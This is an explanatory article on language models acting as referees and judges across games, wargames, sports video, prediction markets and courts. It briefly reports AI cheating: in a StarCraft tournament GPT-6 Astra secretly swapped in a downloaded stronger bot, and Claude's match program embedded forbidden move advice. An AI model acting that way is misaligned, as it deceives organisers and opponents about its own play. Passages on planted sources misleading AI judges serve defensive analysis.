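When the rules fully determine a result, a program should compute it, because a language model can't guarantee a correct or consistent answer. A chess program can check whether a king is under attack and whether any legal move remains, so it identifies every checkmate correctly and gives the same answer each time. Both players can inspect the code and run it again.

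To find the winner of a chess game from a list of moves, a model has to update the position after each move, and one mistake can make the later positions wrong. If it made each update correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have the right position at the end of a 40-move game (80 updates) about 45% of the time. At 99.9%, that would rise to about 92%. Showing the model only the final position avoids this problem but doesn't always show who won, because players can also win on time or by resignation. The survey *Large Language Models and Games* (2024) cites work that used chess to test whether language models keep track of a game's state. How accurately current models can name the winner from a position, a move list or a game log is still an open question.

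Models have had trouble with procedure in more complicated games. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI ran a complete wargame by itself. The story was coherent, but the run had "critical procedural failures". The models followed the rules better and gave clearer rulings when the rules were in a structured format, although the account gives no figures. Wargamer's *Scientists made AIs play D&D with each other* reports on a study in which three models played Dungeons & Dragons combat and also refereed it as dungeon master. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most reliable and DeepSeek-V3 the least. The scores mostly measured how well the models followed and remembered the rules, not whether their rulings were fair, and all three models are now old.

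A model can also pass the calculation to a program. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, connected language models to AFSIM, a program that simulates military platforms and conflicts. According to AFCEA, a defence technology association, the resulting tool produces rulings in about a minute, while older methods could take months. This speed is not evidence of accuracy, because a model can still misdescribe a player's plan to the simulator.

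Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, recommends that in any contest with an AI judge, a program should score whatever it can check mechanically, the judge should score the rest, and the organiser should publish the judge's share of the total. If that share is 15%, replacing the judge can change a contestant's score by at most 15% of the total. That can still reverse the order of two contestants with similar scores.

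### A rule dispute between two models' referees

In December 2026, the website Freedom Bunker reported on a Mortal Kombat II match between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, staged by the YouTube channel Bears Gaming Den. The game paused five times a second, and each model received a screenshot and the fighters' health and positions, then chose its next button presses. The game's own code decided every round, including one that GPT-6.2 Astra won on time with 79 health to 37. Programs are less useful as referees when the wording of a rule leaves room for argument.

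Each model had written a program that described the fight to it and pressed the buttons. The rules allowed this as long as "the model alone chooses the moves". A few minutes into the finals, ChatGPT's referee flagged a line in Claude's program that told Claude to walk forward and throw an uppercut whenever its spear had hooked a dizzy opponent. Claude's own referee agreed that this broke the rule. The creator replaced the advice with facts about the fight, applied the stricter reading to both sides, threw out the game in progress and restarted the finals, which Claude won 6–0.

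Freedom Bunker calls the original code cheating, but the case was less clear because Claude still had to decide whether to follow the advice. The referees had to rule on how much help a player could get while still choosing its own moves. Claude's easy win after the restart suggests that the advice wasn't essential.

The contestants supplied the referees. Claude had built the program that ran the match, and ChatGPT had its own referee check it. This arrangement gives each side a reason to look for the other's violations, but also to overlook its own and make false accusations. When the accused side's referee agrees with an accusation, that agreement is therefore stronger evidence than the accusation itself.

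Suppose that a referee catches 80% of the other side's violations but only 40% of its own side's, and wrongly flags 20% of the other side's legal code but only 2% of its own side's. If the errors are independent, the organiser faces this choice:

| Rule for upholding a complaint | Violations caught | Legal code penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Both referees must agree | 32% | 0.4% |
| Either referee is enough | 88% | 21.6% |

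Requiring both referees to agree prevents most false accusations, but it lets a contestant block a justified complaint by supplying a lenient referee. A neutral person or model could decide cases where the referees disagree, but this would not help with violations that neither notices.

The match is an anecdote involving one dispute, reported second-hand. The creator made the final decision after both referees had agreed. No independent human referees ruled on the same code, so the case can't show whether the models interpreted the rule as people would have.

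Some violations need little interpretation. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Umělé inteligenci není podvádění cizí, ve hře StarCraft chtěla vyhrát nekalým způsobem*, describes a StarCraft tournament in October 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra downloaded a stronger bot and ran it in place of its own. The human organiser restored the original code. A program that compared the submitted files with the running ones could have detected the swap without a judge.

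### Umpires in free-form wargames

In a wargame, players choose actions in a simulated conflict or crisis, and an umpire decides what those actions achieve. Early versions of Kriegsspiel, a Prussian game of the 1820s, used tables and dice to determine the results. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Epstein distinguishes three methods that are still in use. In rigid umpiring, the rules determine the outcome. In semi-rigid umpiring, the umpire can adjust the outcome the rules give, and in free umpiring, the umpire decides without starting from a rule-based result.

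To compare these methods, Epstein had model judges rule again on 378 actions from nine games of one exercise, about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The actions came from a script. Each included a stated chance of success and arguments for and against it. The rulebook turned these into two numbers:

- difficulty = (100 − stated chance in per cent) / 5, rounded, + 1
- modifier = arguments for − arguments against, limited to between −3 and 3, plus any adjustment for resources

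An action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reached the difficulty. In one example under the rulebook, a player stated a 60% chance of success, which set the difficulty at 9. The player had a modifier of 2, so a roll of 10 gave a total of 12 and the action succeeded. Under free umpiring, Gemini 3.1 Pro set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, and the same roll failed. The action's chance of success was 70% under the rulebook and 45% under Gemini's ruling.

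Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same throughout, so only the ruling could change an outcome. The judges did not see the rolls, so they could not choose a difficulty to produce a particular result. The table shows how many outcomes differed between two sets of rulings.

| Rulings compared | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 and its own repeat rulings | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and its own repeat rulings | 6.1% | 13.5% |
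| Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Both judges contradicted themselves much more often under free umpiring. Replacing one judge with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than their own inconsistency would explain, and that difference is uncertain because it comes from nine games.

These figures include only the changes that affected an outcome. With the roll fixed, an outcome changes only if the die lands between the two rulings' thresholds. A 15.9% rate therefore suggests that when Opus ruled again on an action, the action's chance of success changed by about 16 percentage points on average.

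The number of successful actions may change little even when many outcomes do. A panel that took the median of four models' free rulings changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes but raised the number of successes by only eight, so it must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Those changes could matter a great deal to the players concerned. Epstein did not have the panel rule again, so it is unclear whether it was more consistent than a single judge.

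The panel's output also gave no useful indication of which rulings were doubtful. The gap between the panel's most and least generous members was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with whether the outcome differed from the rulebook's. Members could report uncertainty, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Inconsistent rulings matter most when a conclusion depends on only a few rulings. One finding of the exercise, that a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. The number of games in which it held changed each time a judge ruled again. Another finding depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one game of one repeat.

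### Manipulation and bias in wargame rulings

Consistent rulings can still be easy to manipulate. Under Epstein's rulebook, a player who claims a 90% chance of success instead of 60% lowers the difficulty from 9 to 3. With a modifier of 2, the real chance of success rises from 70% to 95%, because only a roll of 1 fails. Listing more arguments in favour also raises the chance. Even without deliberate manipulation, modifiers raised the average chance of success from the 59% that players had claimed to 74%.

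A semi-rigid judge shares some of this weakness because it starts from the rulebook's number. Gemini left the difficulty unchanged in 92.9% of its semi-rigid rulings, and Opus in 16.4%. Free judges followed the stated chances less closely, so an inflated claim would probably help a player less, but their rulings were also less consistent. The players in Epstein's experiment followed a script, so nobody tried to exploit either method. An organiser could avoid the trade-off by taking the difficulty from data that doesn't depend on the player's claim, as traditional rigid umpiring does.

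Epstein's totals can't show whether a judge favours one side. An organiser could test for this by swapping the sides' names while keeping the actions and circumstances the same, then comparing the chances of success before and after the swap.

Research on escalation mostly concerns models as players. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses a preprint by Kenneth Payne in which three frontier models played simulated nuclear crises against each other. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. A model that chooses aggressive actions as a player won't necessarily rule that such actions succeed more often when it is the umpire. Testing that would require comparing its rulings on aggressive and conciliatory actions that experts consider equally likely to work.

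Epstein's experiment measures how much rulings vary, but it cannot show which rulings are better, because no human umpires ruled on the 378 actions and the actions had no correct outcomes to check against. The experiment covers one scenario and is reported in a preprint by a researcher who works on the exercise. Human umpires would not have been a fixed standard either. War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, lists adjudication teams among the variables that are hard to control in wargames.

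Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield (2025), in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, describe a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which faculty and a model umpired together. The model compared the two teams' plans and recommended an outcome. For large battles, the faculty decided the outcome and the model estimated the losses. The instructors had to correct details that the model occasionally invented. They considered the exercise a success, and it shows that the arrangement is workable. It does not show whether the model was a good umpire, because they did not compare its rulings with separate human ones.

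### Fouls judged from video

A sports referee has to see what happened before applying the rules. Semi-automated offside technology, which is not a language model, tracks players' positions, but a foul often depends on how the referee interprets contact.

*RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept video on 925 clips from 11 sports. About 30 certified national-level referees wrote the questions and answers. A second expert checked each clip's labels, and a senior referee settled disagreements. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models, which saw the clips without sound. Guessing would score about 33% on whether there was a foul and 25% on the other questions.

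| Model | Was there a foul? | Type of foul | Penalty | Time of incident | All seven questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 92.5 | 49.6 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 57.2 | 60.3 | 46.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.2 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 38.1 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.4 | 38.8 | 51.9 | 33.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 50.8 | 41.4 | 56.7 | 39.0 | 47.1 |

The high scores on the first question are misleading because the researchers had selected clips that contained incidents, so a model that always answered "foul" would score very well. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL on 20 clips of legal play from each sport. Gemini was wrong on 37.7% of these clips and Qwen on 12.7%. Averaging their accuracy on the two kinds of clip gives 68% for Gemini and 69% for Qwen, which eliminates Gemini's 23-point lead on the original question. Doubao's 92.5% may also partly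 reflect a tendency to call fouls.

That tendency would produce many wrong calls in a real match, where most contact is legal. If 10 of 100 challenges were fouls, then at these error rates Gemini would call about 41 fouls, 7 of them real, and Qwen would call about 17, 5 of them real. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini often read too much into legal contact and sometimes invented events, such as a referee's signal after a normal body check. A player who exaggerates contact could benefit from such a judge.

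The wording of the question also affects the error rate. When the researchers asked which foul had occurred, with "no foul" as an option, Gemini's error rate on legal play was 63.6%. More suggestive wording raised Gemini's rate to 76.8% and Qwen's from 41.6% to 60.4%. An organiser should therefore ask whether there was a foul before asking what kind it was, and should not let the teams word the question.

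Adding sound raised Gemini 3 Flash's overall score from 60.6% to 76.5%. Some of this gain may come from useful evidence, such as the noise of a collision, but the audio also included commentary. Xu and colleagues had found candidate clips by searching the commentary for words such as "foul" and "penalty", so it often contained a strong hint about the answer. They acknowledge that commentary and referees' gestures may provide shortcuts; a model that depends on these is partly repeating someone else's decision.

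Poor knowledge of the rules accounts for some of the errors. Gemini 3 Flash scored 69.3% on 2,684 written questions from referee exams, and Qwen3-VL scored 53.7%. Using basic search to give the models relevant information did not produce satisfactory results on the videos.

The main results include no score for human referees, so the models' 61% can't be compared directly with human accuracy. The referees who wrote the answers could replay each clip as often as they liked, unlike a referee on the pitch. In a fair comparison, the models and qualified referees who did not write the answers would judge the same clips, including some of legal play, with the commentary and the original referee's signals removed. It should also use newer models than those in this benchmark.

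*X-VARS* (2024), an earlier paper on football, presented a model that could discuss incidents as well as classify them. It reported the best results at the time on whether a challenge was a foul and how serious it was, along with a human study of the model's explanations. Outperforming other systems does not show that the model matches human referees.

A model could also help referees without making the decision. *SoccerNet-FoulRet* (2026) tests systems that find videos of similar past fouls and show what referees decided. Seeing these precedents could make referees more consistent, but existing video and vision-language systems performed poorly without further training. A bad match could also mislead the referee, especially if the past foul looks similar but differs in the detail that determined the penalty.

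## Disputed prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events, such as the result of an election. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it trades at 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance of the event at about 30%. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at that price pays $300 and ends up with either $1,000 or nothing.

A prediction market can't pay anyone until someone rules on what happened. This is easy for a football score but can be hard for a diplomatic agreement. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that traders disputed a contract on a peace deal with Iran because the two sides had reached only an interim agreement and the contract required a "permanent" one. Some platforms, such as the American exchange Kalshi, rule on these questions themselves. Polymarket, one of the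 largest, leaves disputes to an outside service called UMA.

### How UMA settles a dispute

Polymarket's *Resolution* sets out the procedure:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the market pays out.
3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which also stands if nobody challenges it.
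4. A second challenge sends the case to the holders of UMA's digital token. They debate it for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about another 48.

The voters can also decide that the proposal came too early or that neither outcome applies. If neither applies, each contract pays 50 cents. Whoever wins the dispute gets their bond back and half of the loser's. UMA has since introduced a whitelist that lets platforms restrict who can propose an outcome, but anyone can still dispute a proposal.

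The bond discourages frivolous challenges, but it has much less effect on traders with a lot of money on the result. In a dispute that goes to a vote, a challenger with no contracts gains $375 by winning and loses $750 by losing, so a challenge pays only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. A trader with 10,000 contracts that will be worthless unless the challenge succeeds gains $10,375 by winning, so a 7% chance is enough.

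### Voters with money on the result

Token holders can vote on markets they have bet on, and those with more tokens have more votes. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, describes a market on whether Israel and Hezbollah would agree a ceasefire. Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian trader, bet $567 that they wouldn't. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders disagreed about whether it counted as a deal with Hezbollah. In the vote, 87% of the tokens went to the view that it did, and Wilhelm lost his bet.

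Such a lopsided vote doesn't show that interested traders decided the result, since most voters may have found that reading more convincing. But the Journal's analysis found that conflicts of interest are common. In more than 300 disputes over the previous year, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (accounts that hold tokens) had more than half the votes. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) describes an earlier case from March 2025 in which one actor used 25% of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way.

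UMA penalises voters who side with the minority. The penalty is meant to encourage correct votes, but it also gives voters a reason to side with the largest token holders even when they expect those holders to be wrong.

The foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. One voter who regularly bet on disputed markets argued that people with a stake research a case properly, while others spend five minutes on it. A stake may encourage research, but it also gives voters a reason to favour one side. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, gives its author's impression that disputed markets "were handled as well as possible".

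### How often models match the final ruling

A language model is an attractive alternative to these voters because it has no bets of its own. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on disputed Polymarket questions. Among 140,582 events, they found 558 that had been challenged at least once, with about $972 million in total trading volume. They used the 259 that already had a final ruling.

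The models had Polymarket's rules and could search the web, but were told to use only information from before the ruling. Each model judged each market three times, and its majority answer counted as its verdict.

| Model | Matched the final ruling | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
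| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Only four markets separate the top three models. Wen and colleagues conclude that models can approximate UMA's vote, but many of these markets may never have reached a vote. The study included any market with a challenge and a final ruling. In the sequence it presents as typical, someone challenges the first proposal but nobody challenges the second. Under Polymarket's rules, such a case ends without a vote.

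Many of the cases may also have been easy to decide by the time of the ruling. According to UMA (2025), more than 80% of disputes concern proposals made too early. If someone proposes a winner before a match ends, the challenge is justified, but the result will be clear a few hours later.

The study doesn't report how many rulings were "Yes" and how many "No", which makes the agreement rates harder to interpret. If 80% were "No", always answering "No" would match more rulings than GPT-4o did.

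Some models may have seen the answer. Wen and colleagues describe no safeguard against later information except the instruction in the prompt, and a search could still return a news report about the ruling. A model could also have learned the result from later news in its training data. The model built for web search had the lowest agreement, so if search results gave answers away, they didn't help every model. A cleaner test would use markets that closed after the models' training and a search tool that blocks later pages.

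### When the ruling itself is wrong

The difference between agreement and accuracy matters especially here because doubts about the voters are a reason to consider models. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model able to match UMA's outcomes could reduce the risk of bias or manipulation in the vote. But if traders with a stake in the outcome had swung a vote to the wrong result, a model would score higher for matching that result than for giving the right one.

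If 80% of the final rulings are correct, a model that matches 90% of all rulings could be right between 70% and 90% of the time. It would be right 90% of the time if it disagreed only with mistaken rulings, and 70% if it disagreed only with correct ones. DeepSeek disagreed with 27 of the 259 rulings. Independent reviewers could read those cases to find out whether the model or the ruling was correct, and a sample of the others to look for cases where both were wrong.

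### Predicting which markets will end in dispute

Wen and colleagues also gave four models the rules of 549 markets that were later disputed and 549 that weren't. The models had to tell the two groups apart using only the text and dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57.0% of the time, DeepSeek 54.1%, Qwen Max 47.3% and GPT-4o 40.0%. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The researchers infer that a market's wording has little effect on whether it ends in dispute, and that later events matter more. However, GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, too far below 50% to be chance, so reversing its answers would have made them 60% accurate. It predicted a dispute for 254 of the undisputed markets but only 144 of the disputed ones (calculated from the published rates). The text therefore seems to contain some information about future disputes, but GPT-4o misinterpreted it.

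Even Claude's predictions would be of little use to a platform. Claude flagged about 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the others. Only about 0.4% of events in the full collection had a dispute, so at those rates fewer than one in 100 flagged markets would be disputed.

### Three models instead of one

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several models could settle markets better than one. An oracle here is any mechanism that tells a blockchain program what happened in the outside world. The test used 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that closed from May 2025 onwards and compared the models' answers with Kalshi's own rulings. These were ordinary markets rather than disputed ones.

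Three models judged each question: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. All three received the same set of up to ten web sources, published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. In one version, the models answered independently and then voted. In the other, each model read the other two's reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

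| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.4% |
| Independent answers, simple majority | 82.9% |
| Independent answers, weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after discussion | 76.1% |

The weighted vote got about 12 more questions right than DeepSeek. Kota calls this difference significant but reports no test of it, and the 1,189 questions come from only 703 separate markets. As with other juries of models, the gain was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Three judges with about this accuracy but independent errors would have reached 91%.

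Discussion changed 45 correct answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to correct ones, a net loss of two among 3,567 answers. These counts don't support Kota's claim that discussion lowered accuracy because confident models talked others out of correct answers. The models in the discussion version must have averaged about 76% before they read each other's reasoning, compared with 82% when they worked alone. The paper describes the first round as identical to independent judging, but the two versions used separate prompts, which may explain the gap.

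Kota doesn't report what the systems cost to run. Independent voting needs three model calls per question and discussion needs six, the last three with longer prompts. Kota cites a cost of about half a cent per ruling for UMA's bot, so several calls would still cost very little compared with a $750 bond. The larger expense would be paying the people who take over when the models are unsure.

Agreement between the models helps identify those cases. When all three gave the same answer with high average confidence, they were right on 97.9% of 563 questions. On the other 626, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time. A platform that accepted the models' answers only in the first group would send slightly more than half of its questions to people and still settle 12 of the 563 wrongly, with no sign of error in the models' answers. Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions,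 so this rule might do somewhat worse on new ones.

### Accuracy by subject

Kota's paper also cites figures for two earlier systems. The first comes from *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025), a report published by Chainlink, which supplies data to blockchain programs. The system used GPT-4o to settle 1,660 Polymarket questions and was right on 89.3% of them.

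| Subject | Chainlink's system | Kota's weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |

Every market in Chainlink's test had more than $100,000 in trading volume, and heavily traded events usually get more news coverage. Kota also points out that Chainlink did not exclude markets whose results might have been in the model's training data. Both factors could have made the test easier.

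Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of subjects. Sports account for 81% of Kalshi's monthly trading volume, according to Astral Codex Ten. If sports had made up 81% of the questions in Chainlink's test, the system would have been right about 97% of the time overall, even with no improvement on politics or cryptocurrency.

The second figure, about 90% for UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot, appears to come from the summary of UMA's June 2025 announcement, which gives "upwards of 90%". The full announcement gives about 78% across more than 3,000 markets. Accuracy rises to 95% when UMA counts only markets that ended in "Yes" or "No", excluding those that ended as too early or 50–50. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) repeats both numbers and says that an earlier bot was about 60% accurate.

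UMA explains that the bot avoids claims it can't fully defend, so some of the gap comes from caution. Waiting too long delays a payment, which is less harmful than paying the wrong side. However, the 95% figure leaves out much of the timing problem, which causes most disputes.

### Why some subjects are harder

A market's subject seems to matter less than whether the judge can access a reliable record. UMA's bot was right 99.3% of the time on sports and asset prices, for which it writes a short program that gets the score or price directly from a data provider. Its accuracy was only 72% on markets about how often someone would say a particular word, even excluding the "too early" cases. For those markets, it has to find the right recording, obtain a transcript and count.

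Kota's models had only web pages to work from, even for questions about prices. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,699.99 between March and the end of 2025. It did, but the models' ten sources were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered "No" because none of the sources confirmed that the index had passed that level.

A forced choice makes this kind of error hard to avoid. Suppose that 41% of events happen, as in Kota's data, and that a search finds proof of 70% of those. When it finds none, the chance that the event happened anyway is

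0.41 × 0.30 / (0.41 × 0.30 + 0.59) = 0.17.

"No" is the better answer but will be wrong about one time in six. Kota recommends letting models say that the evidence is insufficient.

Vass and colleagues also found that their system struggled to count events within a period or put them in order, such as when it had to decide whether Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. News articles rarely record such details.

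Better evidence doesn't help when traders disagree about what the question means. Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Trading on whether it would sell any by 31 May had exceeded $60 million. According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify. Challengers disputed two proposals to resolve the market as "No", which sent the case to a vote. Crypto Valley Journal reports that "Yes" contracts fell below one cent, although nobody doubted that the sale had happened by the deadline.

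A model that went by the date of the sale would answer "Yes" and one that applied Polymarket's note would answer "No", though neither would have the facts wrong. The price had also changed from a measure of the chance of a sale to a forecast of the ruling.

### Misleading and planted sources

A market's rules often name the source that will decide it, and that source may be late or wrong. *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter article from the venture capital firm a16z crypto, describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the official website named in the rules didn't show the change until the next day, so traders who had correctly chosen the 12th lost. Protos gives a worse example, in which the rules relied on a website whose figures for government savings were false. A judge could not have rejected those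 figures without breaking the rules.

Someone with money on a market can also try to change the source used to settle it. According to a16z crypto, someone allegedly edited the online map that was to decide a market on who controlled territory in Ukraine. Such an edit would mislead any judge, human or model, that trusted the map. But a model that searches the web by itself can also pick up pages that the market's rules don't mention, which gives a manipulator more places to plant false claims.

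Using several models offers little protection if they all read the same pages. Kota points out that a planted source would have reached all three models at once, but suggests that a split vote might sometimes reveal it. The study didn't test this. Separate searches would help only if they led to different original sources, since several articles can repeat the same false report.

Traders can also use their money to influence a judge through the market price. One component of UMA's bot rejects an answer if the market price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome (UMA, 2025). After four failed attempts, the bot reports "too early" and tries again later. The price check can catch faulty data, since traders often know the result. But in the Strategy market, where the price implied more than 99% confidence in "No", the check would have rejected a "Yes". A trader who could hold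 the wrong outcome's price above the threshold could therefore block a correct answer, though this wouldn't make the bot give the wrong one.

Platforms can reduce these risks by choosing sources that no trader can edit and saving a copy of them at a set time. They can also refer a case to human reviewers when an important claim comes from only one source. These measures cost little compared with the money at stake in some rulings.

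### Appeals to people and current use

UMA's stated policy is that AI should propose outcomes and people should decide disputes. This protects traders only if someone notices a bad proposal within two hours and can afford the bond needed to challenge it. Wilhelm's whole bet was smaller than the usual bond. Disputes go to token holders, who may have bets of their own, so the people reviewing a model's mistake could be less neutral than the model. Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA, according to the Journal, but traders have no right to this possible remedy.

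In July 2025, UMA's bot was not yet submitting anything to the live system. It started work on a market only after a person had proposed an outcome, and it published its recommendations on X. An audit by the security firm OpenZeppelin shows that disputes under a newer version of the Polymarket contracts still go to UMA's token vote. Kalshi's staff settle its markets, with a review committee for ambiguous cases.

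Some markets no longer need a human or a language model to judge them. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* describes settling questions about asset prices directly from data feeds, with no dispute period, and names Polymarket as a customer. For ambiguous questions, Chainlink's *Prediction Markets* advertises "AI-powered consensus" with confidence scores. The accuracy figures from Chainlink's 2025 test are for a single model on heavily traded markets, so they don't show how well the consensus system would handle disputed markets.

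## Court cases and arbitration

Courts and arbitrators, like those who settle the harder market disputes, often have to decide what a text requires when both sides agree on what happened. Courts have so far used language models mainly as aids. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the point didn't decide the case. Researchers have also had models decide whole cases, and some arbitration services now offer rulings by AI.

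### A war-crimes appeal decided by GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 federal judges and a group of law students had decided in earlier experiments. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The model had to uphold or overturn a lower court's decision, using the facts, both sides' legal arguments, the relevant law and a summary of that court's opinion. Rapoport, in an article written with a federal judge, notes that the human judges had the same material.

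The researchers varied how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The defendant's character had no bearing on the law, so a judge who simply applied the law would respond to precedent and ignore the portrayal. GPT-4o and the students did this, while the professional judges responded to the portrayal and ignored precedent.

According to Tech.co's *Study*, a press account, GPT-4o followed precedent in more than 90% of cases and the students in 85%. The judges' figure, 65%, is how often a sympathetic defendant swayed them, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

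The evidence about the judges is also limited. If the judges were spread evenly over the four versions of the case, only about eight decided each. With 15 judges in one group and 16 in the other, a difference must be roughly 35 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of precedent on the judges.

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) also tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would decide and by telling it to take sympathy into account. It still followed precedent. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

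### A choice-of-law case decided by GPT-5

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary case, which 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger was injured in a car accident, and the judge had to choose which of two states' laws applied. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* lists three things that varied: where the accident happened (Kansas or Nebraska), how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard.

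Under a rule, certain facts lead to a fixed result, as in "apply the law of the state where the accident happened". A standard leaves more to the judge, as in "apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute". Judges had to apply a rule if they were told they sat in Wyoming, and a standard if they were told South Dakota.

The main measure was the share of rulings that reached the legally correct result. The scores in the table come from *GPT-5 одержал победу над судьями-людьми в юридическом противостоянии*, an article on the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua.

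| Judge | Legally correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

With two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. The margin of error for the 61 judges runs from about 40% to 65%, so their result can't be distinguished from guessing. The newest models clearly did better, but the task was a single, fairly technical question about one accident. Judges often have clerks research such questions, and the earlier experiment may have been in the models' training data.

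### Mistakes or legitimate discretion

On one reading of these results, models apply the law more accurately and more equally than judges do. Two defendants with the same legal case should get the same ruling, but a judge's sympathy can depend on things unrelated to the case, such as how well someone speaks. Consistent rulings also let people predict what a court will do and settle without a trial.

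On the other reading, the judges' departures from the law are part of their job. A legislature can't foresee every case, and a judge who may depart from the letter of the law can avoid a result nobody intended. A score for following the law counts every such departure as an error. Posner and Saran acknowledge in *Silicon Formalism* that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion it allows.

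They also argue that if experienced judges are better at judging than students, a model that rules like a student is probably missing something. In his lecture, Posner asked whether the audience would want law students as judges. But judges could be better than students overall, for instance at running a trial or assessing a witness, and still be worse at ignoring sympathy, so their experience doesn't show that letting sympathy influence rulings is good.

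The comparison of rules and standards is a better test, since discretion is much easier to defend under a standard. The judges followed the law more often under the rule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With about 30 judges in each group, a real difference of up to about 25 points could have failed to reach significance. But if discretion explained every departure, the judges would have followed the rule every time, and their overall score of 52% would mean that they reached the expected answer only about 4% of the time under the standard. The experiment would have detected a difference that large, so some of the departures must have come under the rule. The account of Posner's lecture confirms that the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors.

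The models' perfect scores are also easier to interpret under the rule than under the standard. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about the answer under a standard, so a score of 100% means the model always reached the result the researchers considered correct. A model that never used the discretion a standard allows would get the same score.

The war-crimes case reflects better on the judges, because sympathy moved their decisions in a consistent direction rather than producing scattered mistakes. The experiment can't settle whether they were right to let a defendant's character influence an appeal.

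How closely models follow the letter of the law may depend on their instructions. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while people weighed the two against each other.

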